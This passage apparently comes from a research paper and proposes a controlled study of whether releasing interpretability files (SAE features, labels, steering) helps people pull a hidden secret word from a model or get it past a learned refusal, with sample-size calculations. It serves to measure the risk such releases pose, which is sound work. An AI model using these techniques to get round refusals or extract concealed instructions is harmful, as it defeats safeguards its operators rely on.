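Researchers could make that comparison by putting an open model behind a chat interface and treating it as closed. They would randomly assign participants to get either the interface alone or the interface plus the SAE files, labels and sample passages. Both groups would have the same tasks, time limit and number of prompts, and the people scoring the results wouldn't know which group each came from.

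Participants might recognise a public model and download it, so the researchers would need to retrain the model privately and train a suite on the new version. Finding the secret word in models like those of Cywiński and colleagues would be a good task because it is harmless and easy to score. Participants could also try to make the model discuss a harmless subject that it has learned to refuse.

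A third group could receive a fake suite with shuffled labels. People with extra material may try harder or approach the task differently, so comparing the real suite with the fake one would show how much the information itself helps. Other groups could represent recipients who have hosted steering, with or without the files, or who have a related public model. The researchers could give this last group the public model from which they made the private version. Few recipients would have such a close relative, so the result would be more like an upper limit for them.

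The study would need many attempts. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula for the number of attempts in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the suite. Using 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when the suite makes none, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true increase from p₁ to p₂. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the formula gives about 432 attempts per group, or 864 in all.

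| Success without the suite | Success with the suite | Attempts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 20% | 30% | 291 |

With 100 attempts per group, the study would have about a 27 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent, so a negative result would mean little. With 432 attempts per group, a negative result would be more useful. If both groups succeeded 5 percent of the time, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +3 percentage points.

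These figures assume attempts are independent, but attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between the same person's attempts. With 10 attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group would need about 821 attempts, or 83 people.

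Recruiting 166 people who know how to use an SAE would be difficult. Novices would be easier to find, but they might get little from a suite that an expert could use well. AI agents could make many more attempts, but runs of the same agent often fail in the same way, so each run would provide less evidence than an attempt by a different person.
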